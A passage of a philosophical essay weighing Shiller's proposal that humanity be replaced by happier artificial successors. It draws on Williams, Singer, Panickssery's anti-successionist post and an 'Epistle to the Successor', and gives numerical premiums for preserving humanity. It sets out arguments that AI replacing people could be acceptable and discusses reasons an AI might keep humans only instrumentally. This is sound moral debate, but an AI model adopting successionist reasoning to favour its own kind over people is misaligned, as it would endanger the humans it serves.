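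Williams also thinks some of his opponents rely on the idea of cosmic importance themselves. If we say it is simply better for culture and intelligence to flourish than for insects to flourish, it is unclear from whose point of view. Insects are at least as remarkable a product of evolution as we are. A follower of Williams might similarly ask for whom a world of happier artificial beings would be better. Shiller could answer that a good life is good for whoever lives it, but he needs a point of view that includes both humans and the beings that replace them to compare their worlds.

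Philosophers have often imagined an impartial observer who takes in everyone's joys and sufferings. Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu objected that the observer would feel the joys too. Grau replies that a sane person couldn't bear so much suffering, whatever joys came with it. This is probably true, but it doesn't discredit impartial comparisons, because we can weigh suffering without feeling it.

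The observer may be a useful device, but Williams could still be right that loyalty to humanity doesn't need to be justified from the observer's point of view. In his most difficult example, aliens who are wiser and better than we are conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. Williams compares people who resist them with a group defending its culture against outsiders who want to dominate or absorb it. In a passage Grau quotes, he says that loyalty to one's species is "an ethical concept we already have". Singer disagrees. He thinks that if a fair and well-informed judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the "tribal" instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu suggests that people could resist out of self-interest, but Grau rightly says that this changes the subject, since the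 question was whether resistance could be morally justified.

Neither Williams's example nor Singer's reply transfers easily to Shiller's proposal. Williams's aliens impose their decision from outside, whereas we would make Shiller's successors ourselves and nobody would have to take part. When the young people of a small nation freely marry outsiders and adopt a neighbour's language, their grandparents may grieve, but it would be harsh to call the young people traitors. Singer would accept our removal to prevent much greater misery, which is very different from accepting it for successors who do 1 per cent better.

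Artificial successors could speak for themselves, which also removes a distinction that helped Williams. In *The Human Prejudice*, he observes that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves, but that other animals will never do so, and human beings will always have to act as their trustees. Successors could ask why the land should go to human children rather than artificial ones, and "because they are human" would sound to them much as "because they are white" has sounded to people who are not white.

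We might still have a reason to preserve humanity. According to Grau, Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates her. A human being who cares about her family and country might well come to care about humanity through such deliberation. An artificial being who had never cared about anything human might not, and then she would have no reason to preserve us. So Williams's defence fits what Cohen called personal valuing. It can justify people's loyalty to humanity, but it can't give a successor any reason to agree with them.

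A conservative who relies on particular valuing hopes for a reason that anyone could recognise. We can test for one by imagining the inhabitants of a distant planet, quite unlike us, who are about to be replaced by artificial beings whose lives are 1 per cent better. We have no loyalty to either group. Someone who wants to preserve the white-headed duck will probably feel there is some reason for the original inhabitants to continue. But most people would surely feel this much less strongly than they do about humanity, which suggests that much of our resistance to Shiller is partiality, even if some of it is not.

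Savulescu seems to allow a small amount of partiality towards human beings, but he thinks species membership itself is arbitrary because it depends on who can breed with whom, or on how one's chromosomes are built. He expects that we wouldn't mind very much if we discovered that half of all the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that our silicon neighbours would fit the everyday idea. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it may help Shiller. If silicon neighbours are human because of how they live among us, artificial children who grow up in human families might also become human.

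### Successors as heirs

Some philosophers use "humanity" in a way that would include the successors. Finneron-Burns notes that Toby Ord extends the word to any new moral agents we might create, and that Nick Bostrom uses it for intelligent life originating on Earth. In these senses, humanity would survive Shiller's proposal. Finneron-Burns's own definition requires human bodies, so she thinks humanity would end, and she concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without us than for us to go extinct.

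That is hard to accept. A dying composer would have good reason to be more cheerful if she learned that conscious machines would love her music for ten thousand years than if she learned that nobody would ever hear it again. It seems more plausible that successors could preserve part of what we value about humanity. They could keep our libraries and finish our proofs. If we brought them up, they would also have the real connection with us that Handfield thinks is necessary for shared goods.

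Even if humanity is more like a family, perhaps a new kind of being could continue it, since families can adopt. An adopted daughter who learns the family's stories and tells them to her own children continues the family in a way that a stranger who happens to look like them doesn't. But a family that adopts a child usually hopes to have some of its other members around as well.

Shiller's aims may conflict with the conservative's, because how much the successors could inherit from us depends partly on how closely their lives resemble ours. He wants the designers to remove ageing, envy, aggression and unfulfillable desires, which are the subjects of a great deal of human literature. Beings who had never experienced them could study *King Lear*, and might understand it very well, but it wouldn't be about lives like theirs. The conservative may therefore prefer successors who are more like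 us, even if they would be a little less happy.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that human lives yield 100 units of well-being a century, and that a conservative adds a premium of 20 a century for the survival of humanity. The successors yield 101, and they preserve a share *s* of whatever the premium stands for. She should prefer them only if

101 + 20*s* > 120,

which means that *s* has to be more than 0.95. If the successors yielded 110, they would need to preserve only a little over half. These sums make sense only if humanity can survive by degrees. A conservative who thinks it either survives or doesn't will set *s* at 1 or 0, and will have to decide which before she does the calculation.

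### The quarrel over succession

People who work on artificial intelligence now argue about replacement too, and those who welcome it are called successionists. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that at Elon Musk's birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, founder of the effective accelerationism movement, has spoken of his faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Williams might have recognised this faith, since Grau quotes him mocking the thought that our own best qualities were "being cheered on by the universe". That thought is no more plausible when the qualities belong to machines.

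Nina Panickssery gives the clearest conservative reply in her 2025 post *Why I am not a successionist*. She admits it would be hard to justify a theory of value on which only biological humans count, but says her opposition to replacement doesn't depend on one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't agree to have her relatives sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their places. If human extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she objects to choosing extinction for the sake of a better successor.

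This is personal valuing. In reply to a comment, Panickssery accepts that it would be odd for her to claim that other people should prefer her family to their own. But humanity, unlike a family, includes everyone now alive, so they can all share this loyalty without competing over it. It would become divisive only when there were successors to leave out.

One commenter objected that he also has a hardwired urge to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. An innate preference does still need our endorsement, but Panickssery seems to endorse hers on reflection, and few people would, on reflection, give up their preference for their own children. The commenter also said that before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and find that he loved it the way he loves to see a child play. An attitudinal conservative could agree with him.

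Panickssery would accept extremely gradual improvement if each generation endorsed the next. She contrasts our own evolution with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The llamas might be nicer than we are, but she objects because the chimps' own line ends. Her objection fits the view of humanity as a family better than the view that only humanity's capacities matter.

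*The Memetics of AI Successionism* takes a different approach and explains the spread of these ideas by the comfort they offer. It says that many people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous but want to think of themselves as heroes, which is easier if they believe that whatever replaces us will deserve to. This may be true, but it is no better an argument than Shiller's remark that people resist replacement because they are attached to their own existence. Both sides have motives for their beliefs, and those motives don't show which side is right.

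*Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) is a letter to a future AI, updating one that several other writers published in 2023. It tries to give reasons for preserving humanity that don't assume a human point of view, by appealing to what an advanced AI might see as its own best interests. These reasons could be very useful if they work, but they treat humanity as having instrumental value. An AI that accepted them might keep us only until it found something more useful, and Cohen thought we shouldn't treat a Tintoretto that way.

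It is uncertain how many people share Panickssery's preference. She thinks most do, at least about the existence of their own descendants, but cites no survey. A commenter, also without citing a survey, guessed that views about what should follow us vary so much that no outcome would please even half the population.

### A premium over a thousand centuries

Panickssery says she would rather have our descendants spread through space than a better AI, even if this meant less total value. She doesn't say how much less. Suppose again that humanity would yield 100 units of value a century and its successors 101, and that either would last a thousand centuries. In total, humanity would yield 100,000 units and the successors 101,000.

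If the conservative adds a fixed premium of 20 for keeping humanity, humanity's total rises to 100,020, which is still lower than the successors'. Like the slightly better statue, the successors eventually make up for the fixed loss, here in only twenty centuries. Shiller similarly says in a note that the reasons for replacement are stronger because the advantages continue to accrue. If the premium is instead 20 per cent, humanity's total is 120,000, well above the successors', and humanity stays ahead however long the future is.

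The fixed premium makes sense if the reason to preserve humanity comes from something that happens once. Quigley appeals to the pain of severing an attachment, which only the last few generations would feel. Their grief would be no greater if humanity could otherwise have lasted another million years. A penalty for destroying something valuable would also be fixed if its size depended only on the act of destruction. Either premium would favor preserving humanity if the successors were exactly as good as we are, but neither could outweigh even a very small improvement over a long future.

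A growing premium needs a different justification. Quigley suggests that we might reasonably value a familiar thing at 1.2 times its objective value, which would give exactly 20 per cent, but this applies to things we know well, and nobody alive today knows the people of the nine-hundredth century. Object-affecting conservatism explains the growth better, because if humanity has a good of its own, the loss to humanity depends on how long it would have continued, just as a person's death is usually worse for her the more life she loses. Frick's view also fits a growing premium, since he thinks appreciating humanity's value includes wanting it to last.

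But Frick would not want the premium to be a percentage of human well-being, because a percentage premium doubles when the population doubles, and he denies that humanity's value gives us reason to make the population as large as possible. He would do better with a premium of 20 for each century in which humanity survives and flourishes, whatever its size. When all the world's resources go to human beings, this gives the same result as 20 per cent. The results differ if we follow Shiller's suggestion and keep a small human community. If that community receives 1 per cent of the resources, and well-being is proportional to resources, human beings yield 1 unit a century and the successors yield 99.99.

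| Who lives in the thousand centuries | No premium | Fixed premium of 20 | 20 per cent of human well-being | 20 for each century humanity lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human beings | 100,000 | 100,020 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Successors and a small human community | 100,990 | 101,010 | 101,190 | 120,990 |
| Only successors | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |

Keeping the small community means giving up just 10 units over the whole period, so even the fixed premium outweighs the loss. Anyone who gives humanity's survival more than a trivial weight should therefore reject complete replacement in this example. But only the conservative who adds a percentage of human well-being should want the future to be entirely human. If Frick accepted a premium for each century, he would have reason to prefer the shared future to the other two.

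Whether a conservative can be content with this depends on what life in the small community would be like. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, which is enough for universities, orchestras and several languages. They could flourish as well as any nation does now, but they would live in a world run by other beings, on land those beings could take back. Someone who values humanity partly because people decide their own future together might think that much of what she values had already been lost. She could ask for a larger share of the resources, or for a guarantee that the successors couldn't revoke. If a complete handover gains 1 unit a century, keeping the whole Earth for humanity would forgo only 1,000 units, and keeping half would forgo 500.
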